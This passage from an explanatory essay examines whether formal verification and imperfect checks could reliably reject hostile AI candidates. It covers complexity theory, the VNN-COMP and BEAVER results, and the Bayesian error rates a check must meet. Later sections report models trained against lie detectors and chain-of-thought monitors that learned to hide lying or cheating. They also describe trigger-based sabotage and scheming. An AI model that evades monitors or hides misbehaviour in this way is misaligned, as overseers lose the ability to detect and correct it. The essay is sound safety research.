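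Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem decidable. For encoders that mark positions in the text with a repeating pattern, Sälzer and colleagues proved that an encoder that accepts at least one text also accepts one of at most exponential length, because any longer text contains a stretch that can be cut without changing the verdict. This length limit puts the problem for these encoders in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. They also showed that with arbitrary position markers, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

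*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a higher bound for a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. Determining whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Determining whether two of them accept the same texts is equally hard.

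The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues relies on small transformers being able to count. For example, a text might list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a symbol after each. A transformer can check that each number is one more than the previous one, and so accept only texts that contain the full sequence. The proof combines such counters with a tiling puzzle to construct transformers whose size grows polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10^308 symbols.

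| Class | What it means | Worst-case time of known methods | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP-complete | A program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Exponential, such as 2^n | ReLU networks, and encoders with a limit on text length |
| NEXPTIME-hard | Checking a proposed solution can take exponential time | Doubly exponential, such as 2^(2^n) | Encoders with fixed-width arithmetic and any text length |
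| EXPSPACE-complete | The memory needed can grow exponentially | Doubly exponential | Transformers that attend to one position at a time |
| Undecidable | No program gives the right answer in every case | None exists | Encoders with unlimited precision |

The results in the two middle rows rule out a polynomial-time method even if P equals NP. However, they depend on texts that may be far larger than the network. A deployed model has a context window, and Sälzer and colleagues also considered encoders with a maximum text length. With that limit, the problem is NP-complete if we measure running time against the maximum length itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if we measure it against the number of digits in that length, which is seven for a million tokens. The first measure seems more sensible for a large model, since a million tokens is small compared with billions of weights. Agarwal likewise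 treats NP-hardness as the result that matters for deployed language models.

It is also uncertain how well these theorems apply to the attention used in commercial models. The hardness proofs of Sälzer and colleagues use a version that ignores all but the highest-scoring positions. Most language models use softmax, which gives every position some weight, and Sälzer and colleagues left that case open. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) contains a later proof that verification is undecidable for softmax too, but only if precision has no upper limit.

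### The trilemma

Agarwal argues that no check can be sound, complete and tractable at once, and bases this trilemma on two theorems. The first combines the NP-completeness of ReLU verification with Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems. The second is supposed to hold even if P equals NP. It concerns systems that must behave well on an unlimited range of inputs, and the argument is that a fast check has time to try only finitely many.

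She illustrates the second theorem with the threshold programs described earlier, which output 1 only for inputs above θ. A tester who tries n inputs between 0 and 1 divides that range into n + 1 gaps, one of which must be at least 1/(n + 1) wide. Suppose the limit on safe values of θ is in the middle of that gap. A sound tester must then reject every program with θ in the gap, including the safe ones, because they all give the same answers on the inputs tried. For example, a tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't pass any safe program if the limit is 0.05.

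But a tester who knows the limit can try the input 0.05. The program then outputs 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so this one test gives the right verdict for every program except the one with θ exactly 0.05. The proof avoids this by setting the limit after the tester has chosen the inputs, whereas in practice a developer would write the specification first.

Testing is much weaker when a program's behaviour on one input reveals little about its behaviour on others. If a model misbehaves on just one of the 10^5000 prompts, no feasible number of trials is likely to find it. The second theorem is right about this, but only for checks that learn about a network by running it. Agarwal defines a check as any procedure that receives the system and gives a verdict, but then assumes in the proof that two systems that give the same answers on the tests must get the same verdict. That is false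 if the check can read the weights.

In Agarwal's own example, reading θ is a sound, complete and fast check, and linear programming provides one for networks without ReLUs. If P equalled NP, a fast method would also exist for ReLU networks with linear specifications, so the second barrier would not remain, contrary to her claim.

The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, because the first theorem is enough to establish it. But it then adds little to the fact that verification is NP-complete. It is also of little use to a developer who can give up completeness, because a check that wrongly rejects one safe network in a trillion counts as incomplete just as much as one that rejects every safe network.

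Agarwal also tested the trilemma on a trained network with two inputs, 32 ReLUs and one output. The specification required the output to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. She used interval bound propagation, a sound and fast method that passes ranges of numbers through the network. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of this square of inputs. For the whole square, it could only guarantee that the output was at least 0.0002.

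She presents this as evidence of the gap that the second theorem predicts, but the theorem does not apply to this method, because it reads the weights and does not test individual inputs. The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of points, so it may have violated the specification somewhere, in which case the method was correct not to certify the square.

An exact check of this network would be easy. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output there is at a corner. A laptop could examine every corner in well under a second. The interval method failed on this easy problem because its bounds are loose.

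### The hardest network and the typical one

NP-completeness applies to a whole family of networks. If P and NP are different, every fast method must fail on some ReLU networks, but it could still succeed on nearly all the networks that anyone wants to verify. The theory does not define a level of difficulty for a single network, because a program that always prints the correct verdict for that network, "safe" or "hostile", is fast and correct without examining it. The developer still has to find out which verdict is correct and have good reason to believe it.

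Trained networks are a small and unusual subset of all possible networks, and there is some evidence that they are easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues verified networks trained to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Their solver settled many of the ReLUs without trying both the on and off settings, so it examined far fewer than 2^300 patterns. 3-SAT itself is also often easier in practice than in the worst case. Engineers routinely use solvers on formulas with many thousands of variables, though the same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas designed to be difficult.

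A network with 300 ReLUs is a poor guide to one with billions, though. We also can't conclude from a trained network's general design that it is easy to verify, because Sälzer and Lange found that practical networks readily meet the conditions for NP-hardness. Some regularity in what a trained network has learned might make it easier to verify, but nobody has described such a regularity precisely enough to prove that verification becomes fast.

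Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot hold the very large counters used in their proof. They found that one restriction on attention lowers the difficulty from EXPSPACE to at most NEXPTIME: each position attends only to earlier ones and picks the earliest if scores tie. They also say it is unclear whether training can produce small networks with such large counters, since experiments on related questions have given mixed results.

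A trained network could also be harder than usual to check if something has shaped it to resist analysis. A saboteur could make it misbehave only when the prompt contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, so that finding the trigger would require solving the puzzle. A hostile AI that helped to train its successor could do the same. The developer might also cause the problem by accident, by retraining a hostile candidate repeatedly until it passes a flawed check. The retraining could remove the hostility, or it could just make the hostility harder to detect.

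The consequences depend on whether the check is sound. A sound check would reject a network that it could not analyse, so a saboteur could waste the developer's time but could not get a hostile system through. A check that passes any network in which it finds no fault would let the saboteur's network through without warning the developer.

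## What can current tools prove about a neural network?

A sound check helps a developer only if some network worth running can pass it. The best current tools can prove exact statements about networks with up to 138 million weights, but most cover only a tiny set of inputs, such as one photograph with slight changes to its pixels. For large language models, researchers can prove limits on the probability of a bad reply, but only for one prompt and a few dozen tokens at a time. Both kinds of result are much weaker than a proof that a system is not hostile.

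### Bounding and splitting

Consider a network with one input x, which can be any number from −1 to 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The specification is that y never exceeds 1. This is true, because y is just the absolute value of x, but nobody could spot such a fact in a large network. Bound propagation sends the whole range of inputs through the network at once:

1. x is between −1 and 1, so −x is too.
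2. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each ReLU's output is between 0 and 1.
3. The sum of the two outputs is therefore between 0 and 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The method doesn't rule this out because it keeps only a range for each unit and doesn't track that both depend on the same x. Agarwal's experiment with interval bounds had the same problem.

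Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each separately. Suppose we split at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y is again between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every input, so y is at most 1.

The split worked because it settled which ReLUs were on. A ReLU is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative. A tool can split on an undecided ReLU directly, by assuming that it is on in one branch and off in the other. Each split can double the number of cases, so n undecided ReLUs can mean 2^n cases, or about a billion when n is 30. Many cases turn out to be impossible. In the example, the two ReLUs can't both be on, because x and −x are never both positive. A tool can also stop splitting a branch once its bounds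 are tight enough to prove the property there. In the worst case, these shortcuts still leave too many cases to check.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Linear bound propagation keeps a formula in x for each unit, where the simpler method keeps only two numbers. If z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

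The x terms cancel, which proves the specification without splitting. But the line only approximates the ReLU. At z = 0, it gives 0.5 instead of 0. In a deep network, these errors can build up from layer to layer until the tool has to split again.

A smaller range of inputs also helps. If x can only be between 0.4 and 0.6, each of the two ReLUs is either always on or always off, so the network is linear on that range. This is one reason researchers usually try to prove things about small regions.

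### The verification competition

Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, in which 13 tools competed on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for giving no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. A tool that guessed would have to be right more than 15 times for every mistake to gain points overall.

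The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that it also won the previous round. In 2026 it settled 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that propagates bounds but never splits, produced only 544 proofs. Some of this difference arises because the designers of several problem sets removed cases that simple bounds could already prove.

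The verifier Vibecheck came second, with 97% of the winner's points. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. If an AI model can write most of a leading verifier that quickly, these tools may improve much faster than they have so far.

Many of the problems concern local robustness. The designer takes an image, allows each pixel to change by a small amount, and asks whether the network's label could change. A proof shows that no such change alters the label for that image, but it doesn't cover other images. The table lists some of the problem sets.

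| Problem set | Weights in the largest network | Inputs that each proof covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 4,000 | Every state within set limits, described by two to six numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Recognising objects in a room | 7.4 million | Views from a camera that moves about 0.01 mm or turns 0.00025° | 99 of 100 |
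| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | One image, with each pixel value changed by at most 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |

The first row shows progress on the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, when verification took between seconds and days and sometimes never finished. In 2026, three tools settled every case within a limit of about two minutes.

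The second row shows that a proof can cover every situation a system might meet, provided that a few numbers describe the situation and the specification is a physical limit, but neither condition holds for a language model.

The size of the input region a proof covers matters as much as the size of the network. One problem set uses image classifiers that researchers trained to make proofs easier. A network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 was provably right on 66% of test images. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 was provably right on 35%.

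Transformers are also harder to verify than their size suggests. The designers of the ones in the last row kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep because larger ones would be too difficult. (Another problem set includes image generators with up to 68 million weights, some of them built from transformers, but only five of their inputs vary.) A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, which would be a large advance on the winner's 123. However, the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared everything proven would rarely lose points there. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problem sets, which is a reason to be cautious about its perfect score.

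Tools other than ACT also made mistakes. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck gave no such answers. Most of the tools use methods that are sound in theory, but their software can contain bugs, and most of the methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds. Such errors matter more when selecting a superintelligence than in a competition, because one false proof could let a hostile system through. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check, as Coq did for the busy beaver result.

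Two of the problem sets test concerns from complexity theory. One turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. Four tools settled all 100 cases in this set, so the construction is not hard in practice at that size. The other set uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to leave more of its ReLUs undecided without changing its outputs. The two leading tools settled all 120 cases in that set, but third-placed PyRAT settled only 94, so two networks with identical behaviour can differ in how hard they are to verify.

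### BEAVER and language models

The competition's tools assume that each input has one output, but a language model picks its tokens at random, so it can give different replies to the same prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a reply is acceptable. The user supplies the prompt and a judge, which can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same finished reply.

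BEAVER stores the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The tips of the tree are called the frontier, and each tip is either a finished reply that passed the judge, a finished reply that failed, or an unresolved one. The method works as follows:

1. Start with an empty reply, which has probability 1.
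2. Choose the most probable unresolved reply on the frontier.
3. If the reply is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add a branch for each. If it is finished, give it to the judge.
4. Update the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the replies that have passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.
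5. Repeat until every unresolved reply is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or until the budget of forward passes runs out.

Wadhwa and colleagues give the example of a model that answers requests with computer commands. The user asks for a list of files, and the judge fails any reply containing a command that deletes files or changes permissions. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight forward passes:

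| Reply | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` (list all files) | 0.30 | Passed |
| `ls` (list visible files) | 0.18 | Passed |
| `echo ~` (print the home folder's name) | 0.10 | Passed |
| `rm -rf /home` (delete all home folders) | 0.09 | Failed |
| All other replies | 0.33 | Unresolved |

The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore at least 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58 and at most 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. More forward passes would narrow the range, and the bounds hold whenever the user stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that this order of work is the fastest way to reach a given tolerance, because any method of this kind has to expand every unfinished reply more probable than the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

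They tested whether five models with 4 to 70 billion weights would leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They called a prompt safe if the reply had at least a 90% chance of passing the judge, and risky otherwise. If the bounds on that chance fell on both sides of 90%, they left the prompt unclassified.

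| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Checking a prompt on these two tasks took about two minutes. On toxic text, BEAVER used fewer forward passes than a method that drew replies at random and added up their probabilities, yet it proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky. Random sampling is less efficient because it keeps drawing the same likely replies.

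These are real proofs about large language models, but "safe" here allows one reply in ten to fail. Stricter guarantees quickly require more computation, since each tenfold reduction in the tolerance took five to seven times as many forward passes. For Qwen3-4B on the coding task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average from about 220 passes per prompt to about 6,100. Even then, replies with an average combined probability of 15% remained unresolved. A developer trying to show that a catastrophic reply had less than a one-in-a-million chance would have to resolve almost all of that 15%.

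### Bounds that can only show harm

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches the same kind of tree but looks only for harmful replies. The method first collects examples of harmful and harmless replies to a prompt and compares the model's average internal activity on the two groups. The difference gives a direction associated with harm. The search favours partial replies that are probable and close to this direction. Whenever the judge labels one as harmful, the method adds its probability to a running total, and the true probability of harm can't be lower than this total.

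In one test, researchers asked a small Llama model for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. A reply counted as harmful if it named any of three tools. Ordinary sampling, limited to 1,000 tokens in total, found no harmful reply and showed only that the probability of one was probably between 0 and about 9%. The guided search proved that this probability was at least 4 × 10^−8 in one setting.

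The result is sound even if the guidance is unreliable. A misleading direction makes the search find fewer harmful replies, which weakens the bound but doesn't make it false. A developer could likewise use untrusted tools, including AI systems, as long as a trusted procedure confirms whatever they find.

This method can prove a model unsafe but never safe, because a total of zero may only mean that the search missed the unsafe outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with BEAVER on 50 toxic-text prompts for the model Gemma-3-12B. BEAVER proved 47 of the prompts risky, while their own implementation of the one-sided method proved 20. A developer can therefore use a one-sided bound to reject candidates, but not to conclude that a remaining candidate is safe to run.

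### Proofs about guardrail classifiers

AI companies often pair a language model with a guardrail classifier, a second model that reads the text and blocks anything it scores as harmful. A proof that the classifier never misses harmful text would be valuable even if no one understood the main model.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) makes such a proof easy by checking only the classifier's last layer. The earlier layers turn a text into a list of numbers. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A higher sum always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in a box of points comes from taking whichever end of each number's range makes the sum smaller. For example, suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is 0, the first number is between 1 and 3, and the second is between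 0 and 1. The lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, so every point in the box scores at least 0.73.

Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through three classifiers they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew boxes around the resulting points and checked whether every point inside scored as toxic. In every configuration, the box contained at least one point that did not.

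They call these points safety holes, but the result is weaker than that suggests. A box around known examples also contains points that may not correspond to any text, and they could not turn the failing points back into text. The boxes also fitted poorly. A single box they built for the Llama classifier from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of the toxic texts they had held back, so a proof that the whole box scored as toxic would not have covered the other 77%.

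They also tried replacing the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same points. At the threshold that best separated toxic from harmless text, the certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures assume that toxic texts follow the fitted distributions, and an attacker would look for texts that don't.

One of the competition's problem sets has the same gap. It checks small classifiers meant to recognise medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only what the classifier does with those numbers. Even so, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 cases.

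### The distance to a verdict on hostility

| | Competition tools | BEAVER | Guardrail proofs | A verdict of "not hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Usually that a label or number stays within limits | A reply is likely enough to pass a chosen judge | Points near known toxic texts score as toxic | The system would not act against human survival or control |
| Inputs | A small region, or every state of a simple controller | One prompt | Boxes or clouds around known examples | Every situation the system could meet |
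| Length | Usually one forward pass | 16 or 32 tokens | One forward pass | Possibly months of actions and responses |
| Scale | Up to 138 million weights | 4 to 70 billion weights | The last layer of models with up to 8 billion weights | Possibly trillions of weights |

BEAVER could use a better way of classifying replies without any change to its method. If someone built the catastrophe detector that ARC has proposed, BEAVER could prove a limit on how often a candidate's replies to a given prompt would trigger it, though the detector could still mislabel some replies.

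The limit on inputs is more serious. If a model always chose its most probable token, it would have only one reply to each prompt, and BEAVER would only pass that reply to the judge. BEAVER improves on ordinary testing by fully covering the model's randomness, but it covers no more prompts than a tester could try. The model in Hilton's example, which waits for 2032, could pass the test on every prompt that did not reveal the year. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results from 300 prompts to the larger collection those prompts were drawn from, but a hostile system could wait for a prompt outside that collection.

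The method also fails on longer replies, because the probability of a reply shrinks as it gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 32-token reply has a probability of about 0.03, well above BEAVER's tolerance of 0.001, but a 1,000-token reply has a probability of about 2 × 10^−46. BEAVER would never reach the end of the longer reply, and its bounds would stay close to 0 and 1. Harmful replies can be easier to settle, since a judge may be able to fail one after a few words but can pass a reply only when it is complete. The long, safe replies that a developer most needs to certify are therefore the hardest to certify. Agents are harder still, because the tree would also need a branch for every possible response from a website or person, and nobody knows those probabilities.

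For reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 samples of reasoning per prompt and bounded only the answer that followed each one. They did not try to cover all the reasoning that a model might write before its answer. In 164 samples, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking drafted code that passed the judge, but in 80 of these the final answer was provably risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line.

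Scale is less of an obstacle for BEAVER, because it only needs to run the model, without analyzing its weights. But α,β-CROWN can cover infinitely many inputs with one proof because it does analyze the weights. The largest network in the competition was about 500 times smaller than the largest model BEAVER handled, and the vision transformers, which are closest in design to a language model, were about a million times smaller.

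## How accurate would the selection have to be?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is not hostile, so any check available to a developer will sometimes be wrong. The error rate a developer can tolerate depends mostly on how many of the candidates are hostile.

Suppose a developer trains 10,000 candidates and only 100 of them (1%) are safe. The check misses 1% of the hostile candidates and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

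| | Candidates | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Hostile | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |

The check classifies 98.9% of the candidates correctly. But 99 of the 189 that pass are hostile, so a developer who picked one of those at random would have about a 52% chance of running a hostile system.

### The miss rate a developer can afford

Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and a for the false-alarm rate. Hostile candidates that pass make up a share (1 − b)m of all candidates, and safe ones that pass make up b(1 − a). The chance r that a passed system is hostile is therefore

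r = (1 − b)m / [(1 − b)m + b(1 − a)].

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Solving for m gives the highest miss rate that keeps the risk at r:

m = [r / (1 − r)] × b(1 − a) / (1 − b).

The table applies this with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Candidates that are safe | Miss rate for a risk of 1 in 1,000 | For 1 in a million | For 1 in 100 million |
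|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.9% (1 in 11) | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 50% | 0.09% (1 in 1,100) | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 110 million |
| 1% | 0.0009% (1 in 110,000) | 1 in 110 million | 1 in 11 billion |

A mediocre check is enough to keep the risk to 1 in 1,000 if nearly all candidates are safe, but the check has to be about 10,000 times better if nearly all are hostile. For comparison, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online collection of safety limits, includes an international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard's strictest class allows a rarely used system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act. A check that reliable would meet the 1-in-1,000 target if half the candidates were safe, but if only 1% were safe, about 1.1% of the systems that passed would be hostile.

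A stricter check doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. The formula depends on the ratio of m, the rate at which hostile candidates pass, to 1 − a, the rate at which safe ones pass. If a stricter check passes one-ninth as many hostile candidates but also one-ninth as many safe ones, the risk stays the same and the developer has to train nine times as many networks.

The developer also has to know the miss rate. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends on whether the evaluation catches 60% or 99% of misaligned models. If no safe candidate ever fails, the 3% that failed were all hostile. With a check that catches 60% of hostile candidates, they were 60% of the hostile ones, so another 2% of all candidates were hostile and passed. With a check that catches 99%, only about 0.03% were. The post suggests measuring the catch rate by deliberately training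 models with known faults and counting how many the evaluation catches. However, planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in training, and confirming a very low miss rate would take very many such models.

### Repeated selections

Because developers would replace their systems regularly, a risk that may be acceptable for one selection could be too high over many. If each selection has an independent risk r of letting through a hostile system, the chance that at least one of n selections does so is 1 − (1 − r)^n. For r = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 63%. To keep the total risk over 1,000 selections at 1 in 1,000, the risk in each selection would have to be about 1 in a million.

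*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) uses the same calculation to define a "control half-life", the time after which people are as likely as not to have lost control permanently. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per selection, the half-life is 693 selections, or about 13 years at one selection a week. A developer can therefore lengthen the half-life by selecting less often as well as by improving the check.

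But the risks might not be independent. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 mostly reflects doubt about whether the method works at all. Then the total risk after 1,000 selections could still be close to 1 in 1,000, because a method that works would work every time and one that doesn't would likely fail on the first selection. The real risks probably lie somewhere between this case and full independence.

### The cost of rejecting safe candidates

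A sound check with the right specification has a miss rate of zero, but it may reject nearly every safe candidate. Suppose 1% of candidates are safe and a sound check can certify 1% of those. Then one candidate in 10,000 passes, so the developer needs about 10,000 training runs for each system it accepts. If each run cost $100 million, each accepted system would cost about $1 trillion. If 99% of candidates were safe, the developer would need about 101 runs with the same check.

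A developer could save money by training one large network and making many variants of it through cheaper additional training. But the variants would have much in common, so if the original training made one of them hostile, it may have made the others hostile too.

### Combining several checks

A developer could also combine several imperfect checks and run only a candidate that passes them all. Suppose again that 100 of the 10,000 candidates are safe, and that three checks each have a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the errors are independent, about 73 safe candidates pass all three. Each of the 9,900 hostile candidates has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, so the expected number that pass is about 0.01. The risk that a passing candidate is hostile falls from 52% to about 1 in 7,400.

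Suppose that one hostile candidate in 1,000 can pass every check, perhaps because it can detect when it is being tested. About ten of the 9,900 hostile candidates would then pass, however many checks the developer used. With three checks, about 12% of the systems that passed would be hostile. With ten checks, about 22% would be, because each extra check rejects more safe candidates but none of those ten hostile ones.

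Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for making AI safe. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once in one case in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the joint failure rate is still 10%. They compared seven methods, including training on human feedback and debates between AIs, against seven conditions that might make them fail. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these conditions, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and mostly concerns ways of training a system rather than ways of checking it, but the same danger applies to checks. Three tests of behaviour could all fail against a candidate that recognises tests. A developer would then gain more from adding a check of the weights than from adding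 another test of behaviour, even if the check of the weights were less accurate, as long as it failed on different candidates.

### Why training against a check weakens it

When a candidate fails, developers can discard it and train another, or continue training it until it passes. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that only the first approach preserves the value of the check. In his example, 10% of AIs are aligned, 90% of those pass a test, and 90% of the misaligned ones fail. If developers discard every AI that fails and try again, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' theorem. But if they use the test as a training target, and a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned AI pass, the chance probably stays at 10%, because training would make the misaligned AIs pass without making them aligned.

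MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds" into French, and the first who can do it probably speaks the language. Bob advertises the same test and the prize on a poster, which makes the test almost useless because a passer-by who speaks no French gets the translation from ChatGPT.

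Training against a check raises m in the formula. If m reaches 1 − a, hostile candidates pass as often as safe ones and the check provides no information. Discarding candidates that fail leaves m unchanged, but a developer who uses the results to decide what to try next is also adapting to the check, though more slowly.

Experiments support the warning but don't show that the check always fails. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a detector to recognise lies from a language model's internal activity and used it to help score replies during further training. Undetected lies scored higher than the truth, and detected lies scored lowest. Some of the resulting models were mostly honest, while others kept lying in ways that evaded the detector. Honesty was more likely if the detector was more accurate, if the model had less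 opportunity to explore new kinds of reply, and if training kept the model close to an honest starting point, which a developer trying to repair a hostile candidate doesn't have.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor read its chain of thought for signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic reported mixed results from training six deliberately flawed models while asking them why they were complying. The questioning did more good or more harm than ordinary training, depending on whether the model learned to answer honestly or to lie.

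Training against a check may still be worthwhile if it makes more candidates safe, raising b as well as m in the formula. For this reason, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends training on some measures of good behaviour and keeping others for evaluation. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that developers already train on many such measures, and that the ones they leave out determine how well they can measure alignment. If training on one set raised the share of safe candidates from 1% to 50%, the remaining checks could miss about 100 times as large a share of hostile candidates for the same risk. This works only if the training doesn't also teach hostile candidates to evade the remaining checks.

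Even discarding candidates works only if some of them are safe. A reader of MacDermott's essay objected that his ideas for training might nearly all work or nearly all fail. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a training method makes every candidate safe and a 99% chance that it makes every candidate hostile. If the first candidate passes the check from the opening example, the chance that it is hostile is still 52%. But a developer who keeps training candidates until one passes will eventually get one in either case, so that candidate has a 99% chance of being hostile, the same as with no check. Repeated rejections are a warning, because three in a row would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance if every candidate were safe.

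### How many candidates would be safe?

Estimates of the base rate range from almost 0% to almost 100%. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* attributes the most pessimistic view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who expect anything like current training to produce AIs with alien preferences. They expect these AIs to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The essay objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no testable theory.

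A common reason for pessimism is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more possible goals of one kind than another, training will probably produce the more numerous kind unless something favours the other. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this to schemers, AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, whereas a schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips or staples, and would still score well because doing so helps it gain power. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that score well.

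Carlsmith argues that scheming deserves serious weight as a possibility because there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer. He doesn't go further and conclude that training will usually produce schemers, because it might favour non-schemers even if they are rarer. He also gives reasons for optimism. For example, a schemer has to do extra reasoning, which might reduce its score in training. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human AI that has coherent goals, understands its situation and is trained by standard methods.

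Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. More than 10^430,000,000 functions fit those examples perfectly, and almost all of them give wrong answers to other sums, so counting would have wrongly predicted that the network would fail on new sums. By rewarding wrong answers on unseen examples, researchers have built networks that are nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else, but ordinary training avoids such networks. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities reveals little about what training will produce, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

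In the discussion below their essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes answered that the argument should give simpler functions more weight. Addition is much simpler than a function that adds correctly on 992 examples and gives arbitrary answers elsewhere, so with this weighting we should expect the network to learn addition. He thought goals were different because an AI with almost any goal could score well by scheming, and a simple way of specifying an AI might leave its goal to chance. Another participant replied that if simplicity explains the prediction, it is unclear what counting adds. The participant also described an AI that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games fixed this.

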